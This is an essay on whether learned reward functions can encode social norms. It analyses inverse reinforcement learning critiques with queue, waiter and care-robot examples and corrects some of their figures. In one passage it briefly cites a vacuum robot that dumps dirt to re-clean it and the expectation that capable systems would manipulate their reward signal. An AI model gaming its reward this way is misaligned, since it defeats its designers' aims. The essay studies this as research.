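# Can Learned Reward Functions Represent Social Norms? Time, Alternatives and the Limits of Learning from Behaviour

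## Norms, reward functions and learning by observation

A social norm is a standard of conduct, such as waiting one's turn in a queue, that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to hold them to it. In artificial intelligence, a reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of those numbers. Inverse reinforcement learning might connect the two. A machine observes how people behave, infers a reward function that their behaviour would maximise, and then acts on it. If people mostly follow their norms, the hope is that the machine will learn the norms too.

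In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued that this hope is misplaced. They pointed out that norms extend over time and that people judge an action partly by what else the agent could have done. They concluded that inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot train a machine to be moral.

A queue for coffee illustrates both points. Suppose a man is ordering at the counter. You could not tell from a photograph of that moment whether he has done anything wrong. He may have waited ten minutes, slipped in while the woman ahead was looking at her phone, or stepped out to feed a parking meter after asking her to keep his place. Whether he did wrong depends on what happened earlier.

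The alternatives matter too. Someone who waits for ten minutes deserves a little credit if they could have moved through an open gap in front of them, but none if they waited because a steel barrier left no way past, even though a camera would record the same ten minutes of waiting in both cases.

### Norms, habits and preferences

A norm is a standard for what must, may or must not be done, and people judge conduct by it. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm more exactly as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, some action in some context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that each other do so. They call the first condition prevalence and the second normative demand.

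Normative demand separates a norm from a regularity in behaviour. In an example from Malle and colleagues, many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands this of others, so it is only a widespread preference. People do expect each other to queue to order, so queueing is a norm. Someone who only counted how often each behaviour occurs could not tell the norm from the preference.

The two conditions can also diverge over time. When a community's norms change, strong demand sometimes continues after compliance has started to fall. So some common habits have no norm behind them, and some norms are kept by fewer and fewer people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as typically appearing as common regularities of behaviour, which sanctions and social pressure maintain. Since this is only typically true, a regularity is evidence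 for a norm, but sometimes poor evidence.

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing, and blends a model of that behaviour into the agent's own decisions. This takes little effort and may work tolerably in a well-behaved community, but it gives the agent no way to distinguish behaviour that follows a norm, such as queueing, from behaviour that is merely common.

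Norms include obligations (what one must do), prohibitions (what one must not do) and permissions (what one may do). Deontic logic, which studies these notions, defines them in terms of one another. If "obligatory" is the basic term, an act is prohibited when it is obligatory not to do it, and permissible when it is not obligatory to refrain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* also lists the omissible (what one may leave undone) and the optional (what one may do or leave undone) as statuses in the traditional scheme. In the café, waiting one's turn is obligatory, pushing in is prohibited, and letting a stranger go first is optional.

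Norms can still be represented with numbers. Malle and colleagues themselves put normative demand on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed), since "frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden". But their scale measures how strongly a community demands an act, whereas a reward measures how much the act contributes to what the agent is trying to maximise.

### A café with three states

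The usual mathematical setting for reward is the Markov decision process, a model of acting over time. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, lay out its five ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a) that gives a number for taking action a in state s, a table of probabilities for which state comes next, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the basic model it looks only at the present state, which makes it a stationary policy. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

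R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Suppose someone sends a robot to fetch coffee. Its state is the number of people ahead of it in the queue (2, 1 or 0). In state 2 or 1 it can wait, which moves it up one place, or push in, which takes it straight to state 0. In state 0 it can order, which yields a reward of 10 and ends the task. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let p be the penalty for pushing in. Starting in state 2, the two plans worth comparing are to wait twice and then order, or to push in immediately and then order.

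| Plan | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, wait, order | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Push in, order | −p | 10 | – | 9 − p |

With no penalty, the robot pushes in, because pushing in is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.1. Any penalty above 0.9 for pushing in makes it wait. So a reward function can produce queueing, at least in this café.

It does so by penalising pushing in, and a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. With a penalty of 1 and coffee worth 10, the robot waits. If the coffee is worth 20, waiting is worth 16.2 and pushing in is worth 17, so the robot pushes in. A designer who wants a prohibition that always holds needs a penalty large enough to outweigh anything the robot could gain, which is possible as long as the possible gains have a known upper limit.

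The model is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the present state, the action and perhaps the next state. In the café, a robot with nobody ahead of it is in state 0 whether it waited or pushed in. The penalty covers the act of pushing in when it happens. But suppose a robot that has pushed in ought to step back and let the others order first, while a robot that waited has no such duty. No reward on state 0 can treat the two robots differently, because state 0 does not record how the robot reached it.

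The obvious repair is to record in the state how the agent reached the front. If state 0 is split into "at the front, waited" and "at the front, pushed in", the reward can tell the two apart again. A state to which the designer has added a record of the relevant past is called an augmented state. Arnold and colleagues base their one formal proof on this kind of missing information, and much of the dispute is about who supplies the record and how they know what to put in it.

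### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and looks for behaviour that maximises them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the standard statement of the reverse problem, which is to extract the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. The agent whose behaviour the machine observes is called the demonstrator. In the easy version of the problem, the machine knows the demonstrator's whole policy, while in the realistic version it has only a finite number of recorded runs. The definition has hardly changed since. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the algorithms as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations.

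A machine that learns by observation can copy behaviour directly or infer a reward function that explains it. Russell's reason for inferring one, given in slides published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with advanced AI), is that a value function is a succinct explanation of what the other agent is doing. An explanation carries over to new circumstances better than a list of moves. If the café opens a second till, a robot that has memorised "shuffle forward twice, then order" is stuck, while a robot that knows the customer wanted coffee and disliked pushing in can work out a new plan.

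Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. Suppose an observer watches a customer wait behind two people, and assumes that the customer's reward has the form used above, with a value c for the coffee and a penalty p for pushing in. Waiting is optimal whenever p is at least 0.09c, so the observer learns only that p meets this minimum. It could be exactly that large or a thousand times larger. The behaviour also fits an indifferent customer, for whom c and p are both zero, because every policy is optimal under a reward of zero. To choose among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell proposed a heuristic of preferring one that maximises the margin by which the observed policy outperforms suboptimal policies.

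More data of the same kind does not remove the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour cannot identify the reward. They propose a solution for problems with entropy regularisation, where the demonstrator's objective favours some randomness in its choices. How often the demonstrator makes its less favoured choices then gives information about how much worse they are, so a customer who pushes in one time in fifty reveals more about p than one who never does.

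### Why learning from behaviour appealed

By the middle of the 2010s, both established ways of giving a machine standards looked bad. One was to write rules. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) illustrates how rules go wrong with self-driving cars in San Francisco that stalled in front of things like a windblown plastic bag, because their programmers had told them to avoid contact with moving objects.

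The other was to write down a utility function, a numerical statement of what is worth having. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) consider encoding all of a country's laws in such a function. They thought that nobody could yet produce even a literal version, and that it would work badly because legislators write for people who already share the background values needed to apply a statute sensibly. Small cases fail too. In a textbook example they repeat, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again. They also expected very capable systems that learn from a reward signal to try to manipulate that signal.

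This explains the interest in systems that acquire values while running. They wrote that inverse reinforcement learning "may offer a viable approach", since a system could infer the preferences of a rational or nearly rational actor from what the actor does. This is one hedged sentence in a long list of research topics, and the next sentence mentions alternatives, including methods inspired by how humans acquire ethical values. Arnold and colleagues treat the suggestion as a more definite programme than it was.

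Russell was more optimistic about the idea in a 2015 interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. In his example, a domestic robot that sees its owner get out of bed, make coffee and then look happy should conclude that coffee is part of what humans value in the morning. He thought that, to the extent that behaviour reveals values, one might hope to prove that a machine will learn most of them, with perhaps some "bits and pieces left in the corners".

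But coffee in the morning, like the milk, is a preference, so the example leaves open whether the same inference would find a norm. Russell also mentioned richer evidence, the vast record in books, in films and on the web of what people do and how others react, including who goes to jail and why. Unlike the sight of someone making coffee, a record of who goes to jail is evidence of normative demand.

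Russell may not have wanted machines to learn norms at all. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he denies that anyone he knows in the field means to put a single universal set of human values into a machine, and the article reports that he regards trying to impart "values" and "ethics" to AI as a dangerous folly. Building a machine that predicts what people want is a different project from building one that acts as people are entitled to demand. The two coincide less often than the word "alignment" suggests. For example, a customer at the back of a queue wants to be at the front, but the people ahead are entitled to be served first.

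Abel and colleagues did set out to address ethics. They argued that rule-based systems need every ethical rule in advance and cannot learn new ones or act sensibly while unsure which apply. One of their examples was a robot architecture by Briggs and Scheutz that rejects improper commands, so the 2017 critique, which Scheutz co-wrote, was partly a reply to them. Abel and colleagues' design uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the state directly and must infer it from observations. The correct ethical utility function is part of this hidden state.

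Stuart Armstrong's toy problem Cake or Death shows how the design works. An agent assigns equal probability to baking cakes being ethical and to killing people being ethical. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. Baking at once therefore has an expected value of 0.5, and killing at once has 1.5. The agent can also ask a companion which is ethical, without losing any value, and then act on the answer. This plan has an expected value of 2 (half of 1 plus half of 3), so the best policy is to ask. In a second problem, a robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the robot should first ask whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot.

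Abel and colleagues expected the agent to learn from human feedback and ordinary language as well as from demonstrations. The agent chooses actions based on everything it has observed so far, but its reward is a function of the current hidden state and action. Its memory of past observations helps it find out which utility function is correct. However, a norm about the past can enter that function only if the designer has included the relevant past in the state.

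Later work still weighs rules against learning. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) place methods on a spectrum from fully hand-coded to fully learned. They put inverse reinforcement learning at the learned end, next to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a language model's outputs and the rankings guide its further training. They found that most methods sit at one end or the other, and they argue for methods in between.

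### What the 2017 critique adds

Arnold and colleagues focus less on who supplies the training data than on what people evaluate when they make ethical judgements. They name four things: intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened, or what someone would have done, if something had been different). Their running example is a person opening a fire hydrant, where the physical action is the same however these four things vary. The person's intention affects which consequences, such as a flooded street, others hold them responsible for. Their reasons might be to get water, put out a fire or save a house. The norms may conflict, since an emergency limit on water use could be in force during a drought. The counterfactuals concern what else the person could have done, and whether they would have opened the hydrant on an ordinary day.

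They also use the example of a queue. A system might learn to associate the words "this is standing in line" with the right behaviour. But a person who asks it what it is doing could want to know how it learned to do this, why it is doing it now (to get a ticket), or which norm applies (this is how a line works). They argue that tracking preferences does not give a system the internal structure it would need to distinguish those answers. Behaviour also does not correspond neatly to norms. One person calls a nurse for someone in pain, and another rushes over to hold the patient's hand. These look like opposed responses to an observer, but both fulfil the norm of attending to the sufferer.

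Part of this objection goes too far. Arnold and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning behaviourist, which fits its evidence but not its conclusions, because the method attributes a hidden goal to the demonstrator, and a goal is at least a crude sort of reason. The method can also handle some counterfactuals, because a policy covers states the agent never reaches and the reward function ranks actions the agent did not take. With a penalty of 5, the café robot could report that pushing in would have scored 4, against 8.1 for waiting. It could not report what the 5 stands for, because the same number could represent a rule against pushing in, fear of an argument, or a dislike of brushing against strangers. The objection therefore has real force for norms, but rather less for intentions.

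They propose a hybrid in which the agent stores explicit norms that it can inspect, reason with and cite, and pursues reward only within the limits of those norms. They agree that hand-coding all of morality is hopeless, and want the agent to acquire norms from observation and from instruction in ordinary language. Both sides therefore accept learning, but they disagree about whether it should produce a numerical reward for each step or a norm that the agent can state.

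### Three questions about any norm

The 2017 paper moves quickly between complaints that need separate answers, and evidence for one of them can pass for evidence for another.

One question is whether any reward function can express the norm, meaning that maximising it would produce the conduct the norm requires. This question doesn't depend on observation, because a designer could write the function by hand. The answer depends on what the states record. In the three-state café, a reward function can express the ban on pushing in, but not the duty to step back afterwards unless someone splits state 0.

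Even if a reward function can express a norm, observed behaviour may not identify which norm is at work, or whether one is at work at all. Many reward functions may fit the data equally well, but they predict the same behaviour only in the conditions observed. When the coffee doubles in value, or the steel barrier comes down, customers with penalties of 1 and 100 behave differently, and so do the machines that learned from them.

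Another consideration is whether the agent can account for its conduct by citing the norm it acted on, admitting a breach, and taking correction from the people affected. Abel and colleagues partly conceded this point a year before the critique appeared. They listed interpretability among their open problems and knew of no algorithm that could put an agent's predictions and valuations into compact, understandable words. A robot could queue flawlessly for years without being able to explain to the person behind it why it is standing there, or it could recite the rule about queues while pushing in.

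## Two duties that need a memory

The formal part of the 2017 critique needs only three states and two norms. Arnold and colleagues use p, q, r and s for four statements, each true in some states and false in others. Whenever p holds, the first norm requires the agent to bring about q at the next step and r at the step after that. Whenever s holds, the second norm also requires the agent to bring about q at the next step, but r must not hold at the step after that.

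They don't say what the letters stand for, but the letters could describe where a robot waiter is. In this example, p holds in the kitchen (state s0), q in the corridor (s1), and both r and s in the dining room (s2). The kitchen norm then requires a robot that has been in the kitchen to go through the corridor into the dining room. The dining-room norm requires a robot that has been in the dining room to go into the corridor and then not come straight back, which leaves only the kitchen.

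In the kitchen and the dining room the robot has no choice, since its only action, a0, takes it into the corridor. In the corridor it can take a1, which leads to the dining room, or a2, which leads to the kitchen. A robot that starts in the kitchen and obeys both norms moves like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | kitchen | corridor | dining room | corridor | kitchen | corridor |
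| Action | a0 | a1 | a0 | a2 | a0 | a1 |

The right action in the corridor alternates between a1 and a2, but the corridor is the same state every time.

### Why a Markov reward cannot require the alternation

Under a Markov reward, whatever the robot can earn from the corridor onwards, it can earn regardless of how it got there. Let V be the most it can earn from there. The two choices are worth

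dining room: R(s1, a1) + γR(s2, a0) + γ²V

kitchen: R(s1, a2) + γR(s0, a0) + γ²V

Neither line depends on the past. If one choice is worth more, it is worth more on every visit, so the robot should always make it. If both are worth the same, the robot loses nothing by always making the same one. Either way, some stationary policy is optimal. The same reasoning works for any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and Arnold and colleagues cite a textbook by Puterman for the proof.

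They add that every stationary policy breaks the norms 50 percent of the time, whether it fixes one action in the corridor or picks at random. This figure is wrong, and the true rate is mostly higher. A robot that always turns towards the dining room gets its first trip right. After that, it always arrives from the dining room and goes straight back, so it breaches a norm on every later visit to the corridor. A robot that always turns towards the kitchen never serves anyone and breaches the kitchen norm every time.

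Now suppose the robot picks the dining room with probability x on each visit. In the long run it has come from the dining room a fraction x of the time, and it then breaks the norm with probability x. It has come from the kitchen a fraction 1 − x of the time, and it then breaks the norm with probability 1 − x. Its failure rate is therefore

x² + (1 − x)²

This is 1 for either fixed choice, 0.82 when x is 0.9, and one half only when the robot tosses a fair coin.

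The figure of one half fits a different test, in which the policy's choice at each corridor visit is compared with a recording of a waiter who obeys both norms. The waiter takes a1 on half of the recorded visits and a2 on the other half, so any stationary policy, fixed or random, disagrees with the recording half of the time. The claim may rest on this calculation. But a robot that acts for itself doesn't follow the recording, and its mistakes determine where it arrives from next.

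The conclusion still holds after the correction, because no stationary policy obeys both norms. But Arnold and colleagues' claim that no reward function captures the norm-abiding behaviour depends on what "captures" means. A reward of zero everywhere makes the alternation optimal, since it makes everything optimal. Other rewards also make the alternation optimal. For example, with γ = 0.9, the robot could receive 1 for entering the dining room, 0.1 for entering the kitchen, 1 for leaving the kitchen and nothing for leaving the dining room. The trip from the corridor to the dining room and back is then worth 1, and so is the trip to the kitchen and back (0.1 + 0.9 × 1).

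A Markov reward on these three states can permit the alternation but not require it. If the alternation is optimal, then a1 is a best choice on some visits to the corridor and a2 is on others. The values of a1 and a2 never change, so they must be equal. The robot has no other choices to make, so every policy is optimal, including the one that never leaves the kitchen side.

An observer that assumes an optimal demonstrator would therefore conclude that the waiter doesn't care which way it turns. An observer that allows for some randomness would do no better, because it would see a1 and a2 equally often and infer that the waiter chooses between them at random. A robot built on that inference would break the norms half the time.

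### One bit, and who supplies it

Augmenting the state fixes this example, as it did in the café. The corridor becomes two states, "corridor, came from the kitchen" and "corridor, came from the dining room", so the robot has to remember one bit. The reward is 1 for going from the first state to the dining room or from the second to the kitchen, and 0 for everything else. Only alternating between the rooms earns 1 on every visit to the corridor, so no other behaviour is optimal. With γ at 0.9, its return from the corridor onwards is about 5.26, and a single lapse lowers this to 4.26.

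Arnold and colleagues expected this reply. They grant that someone could call the example contrived, and that in practice the agent might have all the information it needs. They answer that an agent able to obey every conceivable norm would need its entire history in each state. It would then never be in the same state twice, so nothing it learned about one state would carry over to another. They describe two ways to avoid this problem. "Moral grouping" would start from full histories and merge those that are morally alike. "Moral splitting" would start from ordinary states and divide them only where some piece of history is morally relevant, as with the corridor. In their view, either process would be external to inverse reinforcement learning.

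Tracking full histories is a real problem, because after 20 visits to the corridor the waiter has more than a million possible histories. But these two norms only require telling two groups of histories apart, and a waiter doesn't need to follow "every conceivable norm". The current state also often contains the needed information. A waiter coming from the kitchen is usually carrying full plates, so a state description that includes the plates needs no extra bit.

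The point about who chooses the record is harder to answer. A defender of reward learning can correctly reply that designers always choose the states, so the corridor comes from outside the method just as much as the bit does. But designers can describe a corridor without knowing anything about waiters' duties. To add "came from the kitchen" rather than "has passed an even number of guests", they must already suspect what the norm is about, which the method was supposed to find out.

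A learner could look for the bit instead. In the recording, the present state predicts the waiter's next turn no better than chance, but the last two states together predict it perfectly. A program that detected this would be learning what to remember as well as what to reward, which goes beyond the standard problem. Arnold and colleagues recommend something similar, learning a small automaton from recorded runs. So their conclusion holds for inverse reinforcement learning "by itself", as they put it, but not for reward functions in general.

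### Limits that remain for stationary behaviour

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) points out that some of the people behind the 2016 proposal to use reinforcement learning for ethics later helped show that a single numerical reward cannot capture some common goals.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner who maximises whatever reward she gives him. They consider three forms that her task might take:

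- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must score higher than every other policy (in the strict version they must also tie for the best score);
- an ordering of policies, some better than others, which the scores must reproduce;
- an ordering of trajectories, that is, of particular sequences of states and actions up to some fixed length.

They prove that for each form there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works.

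One example covers all three. Suppose a robot passes people in two corridors, one after the other. It may keep left in both or keep right in both, but it must not switch sides, because switching confuses people. Let L1 and R1 be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and L2 and R2 those in the second. The acceptable plans are worth L1 + γL2 and R1 + γR2, and the unacceptable ones L1 + γR2 and R1 + γL2. Both pairs add up to L1 + R1 + γ(L2 + R2), so the acceptable plans cannot both be worth more than both of the unacceptable ones. The proof in the 2021 paper uses the opposite case, in which the agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Another example in the paper is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid.

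No stationary policy could do what the norms required of the waiter, whereas here a stationary policy can behave acceptably by always keeping left. The problem here is that no Markov reward can make both conventions acceptable without also making a mixture of them acceptable. If Alice is happy to pick one convention for Bob, her problem disappears, because she can give a reward of 1 for keeping left and 0 for keeping right.

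Abel and colleagues' theorem concerns finite environments with fixed states, actions and discount factor. The reward must be deterministic and Markov, and the policies deterministic and stationary. They compare policies by their expected total reward from the starting state, and set aside how Bob learns. Fixing the states rules out the obvious repair, letting the robot remember which side it took. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that rewards defined on whole histories may not be a reasonable target for learning, because the number of cases grows very quickly with the length of the history. Arnold and colleagues had the same worry.

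Comparing policies by their total reward from the starting state also means that two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches must get the same score, so no reward function can give a higher score to the one that would have behaved better there.

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms, based on linear programming, that Alice can use. Given a finite environment and a task, the algorithms return a suitable reward or report that none exists. They run in polynomial time (the work grows manageably with the size of the problem) if the reward can take any numerical value. If it can take only a few fixed values, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

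They used one of the algorithms to estimate how common the failures are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked how many of the sets a reward could express. Some sets failed in nearly every setting, and more failed as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore also occur outside specially built examples. This is weaker evidence about norms, because a community's norms are not random sets of policies, and many norms permit a family of fairly similar policies.

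### Priorities, gambles and ways back

How much a reward can express depends on what counts as expressing a task. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that if a task is just one stationary, deterministic policy, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They think this standard is too weak because training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments. The reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. They therefore require a reward that puts all policies in the right order, and they show that for three kinds of task, usually no Markov reward does this.

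Some tasks have several objectives, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. The theorem assumes that all the rewards, including the single one, share the same environment and discount factor. Under those conditions, a single Markov reward can't express the goal of doing as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst. For example, if a waiter wants to look after the worse-served of two tables, the next move depends on which table has had more attention so far.

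The theorem also rules out strict priority, in which one objective always comes first and a second only breaks ties (except in degenerate cases, such as when both objectives rank policies identically). This matters for norms because a prohibition looks like an objective that comes first. In the coffee queue example, waiting was worth 8.1 to the robot and pushing in was worth 9 − p, where p is the penalty. If not pushing in has strict priority over coffee, and the robot can also leave with nothing, worth 0, a penalty above 0.9 still ranks the right plan, waiting, first.

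One worse policy leaves at once. Another usually waits its turn but pushes in from the back of the queue one time in a hundred. Under strict priority, leaving is better because it never risks pushing in. But the second policy is worth 0.99 × 8.1 + 0.01 × (9 − p), which is more than the 0 from leaving unless p is above about 811. If it pushes in only one time in a thousand, p must be above about 8,100, and no finite penalty is large enough for every frequency.

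People may not want that ranking. Someone who goes without coffee for life to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of pushing in seems to misunderstand the norm against pushing in. For norms that people do treat as absolute, the theorem is a reason to keep the norm out of the reward. Makarova and Abbas do this by using the reward to describe only the agent's mission and a logical formula to state the norm. Their algorithm searches for the highest-scoring policy among those that satisfy the formula, but it is only guaranteed to find a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes cannot improve.

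The second kind of task involves risk. Most people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution with a concave function of the payoff, one that rises more and more slowly. If the function is the square root, the sure 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

Skalse and Abate show that in general you cannot build the square root into the reward. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the total under one reward is the total under the other, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant. A square root does not have this form. The problem is again that a Markov reward leaves out the past, and whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected.

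The phrase "all trajectories" matters here because it includes sequences that are impossible in the agent's actual environment. In an environment with only one gamble, a designer can write 2.24 in place of 5 and 3.32 in place of 11. Skalse and Abate accept that such tricks work in environments that branch like a tree. But they reply that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

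The third kind, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what the agent could do. Their example is the instruction that you should always be able to return to where you started. A robot can satisfy this without ever going back, so rewarding returns would reward the wrong thing. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express the task exactly if the designer lists the places from which there is no way back and penalises entering them. But if someone fits a door that locks behind the robot, the list is out of date. They prove that no single ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment, unless the task never depended on what was possible. A list may still be good enough for a robot that stays in one building where the locks rarely change.

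### From temporal logic to reward

Norms like the waiter's can be written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. It adds operators such as always (□), next (○), eventually (◇) and until (U) to ordinary logic. The two norms become

□(p → ○(q ∧ ○r))

□(s → ○(q ∧ ○¬r))

where → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The top line reads: always, if p holds, then q holds next and r holds right after that.

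Not every such formula has an equivalent Markov reward, so a designer cannot always write the norm in logic and leave the rest to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The measure of success is the long-run average reward per step, with no discounting. A car that obeys will visit the station, return to the road and stay there, so its long-run average is the reward for staying on the road. A car that never fills up has the same average. No Markov reward can therefore separate the two, even if the designer knows exactly how the environment works.

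Discounted rewards don't help with this example either. The car has to turn off at the junction once and drive past it every time after that, so the argument about the corridor applies again. Adding a small memory that records whether the car has visited the station zero times, once or more than once does help. The same paper proves that a reward with a finite memory of this kind, called a reward machine, is enough for every formula of linear temporal logic if the environment is finite and the agent can fully observe its state.

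Memory doesn't solve every problem, though. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied the simple goal of eventually reaching some state when the designer does not know the transition probabilities. They proved that in some environments no discounted reward fixed in advance, even one that depends on the entire history, gives the right optimal policy for every possible set of probabilities.

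Discounting causes this failure. Suppose a robot has to return a borrowed book eventually, and earns a reward of 1 when the book arrives. A fast courier delivers in one step but loses one book in ten. A slow courier takes 50 steps and never loses any. If all that matters is returning the book, the slow courier is the right choice. With γ at 0.9, however, the expected discounted reward is 0.81 for the fast courier and about 0.005 for the slow one. A designer who knew these figures could set γ to 0.999, which changes the rewards to about 0.90 and 0.95. But a courier who takes 5,000 steps would bring the problem back, and a designer who doesn't know how slow the couriers are cannot choose a safe γ in advance.

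Averaging over the long run avoids this, because a delay at the start doesn't affect the average. Alur and colleagues show that, given a little memory, it works both for reaching a state eventually and for staying safe forever. Norms about repetition are harder. Suppose you ought to keep visiting your grandmother, with no limit on the time between visits. Visiting every week and every ten years both satisfy this norm, but an average tends to favour whichever pattern yields more reward per step. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine can express such a norm in all environments if its only input is whether a visit is taking place. They left open whether a reward machine whose input also includes the states and actions could do so, and the 2024 proof about finite memory showed that it can.

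*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) changes the logic instead. Formulas without discounting are very sensitive to tiny differences in probability. A robot with no chance of pushing in will keep an "always" norm forever, but even a one-in-a-million chance at each step makes it certain to break the norm eventually. Discounting removes this sensitivity, and in certain cases a reward with memory can then express the formula. But the norm is no longer quite the same, because a breach next year counts for less than one today.

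## A care robot that must remember consent

A year after the three-state proof, the same group ran a real algorithm on a norm that matters to people. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a robot that looks after a sick person and should give care only when that person wants it. The patient says yes or no from time to time, and the robot must follow the latest answer until the next one.

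At each step the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays silent. The state consists of the patient's current signal (consent, withdrawal or silence) and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so there are six possible states. The robot then either gives care or doesn't. Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the patient's wishes never change without a signal.

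They wrote the norm as a logical formula and used a planning program that followed it to generate 30 example runs of 30 steps each. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward function from these runs, and a robot that maximised this reward then acted for another 30 runs. They repeated this procedure 500 times. In every trial, the robot either gave care without consent or withheld care that the patient wanted on 30 to 70 percent of the steps.

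Kasenberg and colleagues argue that the problem is missing memory, because the right action depends on the patient's last signal, but the state includes a signal only at the step when the patient gives it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward for which some stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, is optimal. They therefore conclude that this method cannot learn the norm.

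### What the last action gives away

This explanation doesn't fit the world they built. Consider a robot that obeys any new signal and otherwise repeats its last action:

| Care at the last step? | Signal now | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | No care |
| No | Consent | Care |
| No | Withdrawal | No care |
| Yes | None | Care |
| Yes | Consent | Care |
| Yes | Withdrawal | No care |

Suppose the patient says yes at step 4, and the robot gives care. At step 5 the patient is silent, but the state records that the robot gave care at the previous step, so it continues. If the patient says no at step 12, the robot stops. From then on, the state records no care at the previous step, so the robot continues to give none. The robot never breaks the norm, although it looks only at the present state, because as long as it has always obeyed, it can infer what the patient last said from its own last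 action.

A Markov reward can express this policy too. The designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for taking the action in the table and 0 for taking the other one. Kasenberg and colleagues' definition of a reward function allows such rewards for actions. Only a robot that follows the table at every step receives 1 at every step, so no other behaviour is optimal. In the waiter's corridor, by contrast, no Markov reward could require the right behaviour.

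The learner had less to work with. Kasenberg and colleagues gave it one feature for each of the six states, so it could attach a number to being in a state but not to taking an action there. With a reward of that sort, action a in state s is worth

R(s) + γ × (expected value of the next state after a)

The next state consists of a record of the action a and a fresh signal whose probabilities never change, so the second term depends only on the action. If giving care is worth more than withholding it in one state, it is worth more in all six. The best robot therefore either always gives care or never does, unless the two actions are worth the same, in which case either choice is optimal under the reward.

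The patient says yes at one step, but the resulting care first appears in the state at the next step, when the state usually no longer shows the yes. A reward function defined on single states therefore cannot reward the robot for matching its care to the patient's answer.

The reported error rates fit this diagnosis. Suppose the robot should give no care until the patient first consents. Over 30 steps, a robot that always gives care is wrong about 58 percent of the time on average, and one that never gives care is wrong about 42 percent of the time. Across 500 trials, chance would spread the results some 12 or 13 points either side of those averages, giving a range of roughly 30 to 70 percent. A robot that tossed a coin at every step would be wrong half the time on average, but over 900 steps its error rate would rarely fall outside 45 to 55 percent. These figures are calculated from the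 published description, without rerunning the program, and the algorithm may have done something more complicated. Even then, a lack of memory cannot explain the failure, because a robot can follow the norm without memory.

Two changes to the example would make memory necessary. The first is to remove the record of the last action. The robot then sees only the signal or silence, and when there is silence it has to guess. Silence takes up 80 percent of the steps, and any fixed guess is wrong in half of those steps in the long run, so the best stationary policy errs 40 percent of the time. This change is realistic, because a robot that leaves the room to charge its battery comes back to a state that shows no care at the last step, whatever the patient said before it left.

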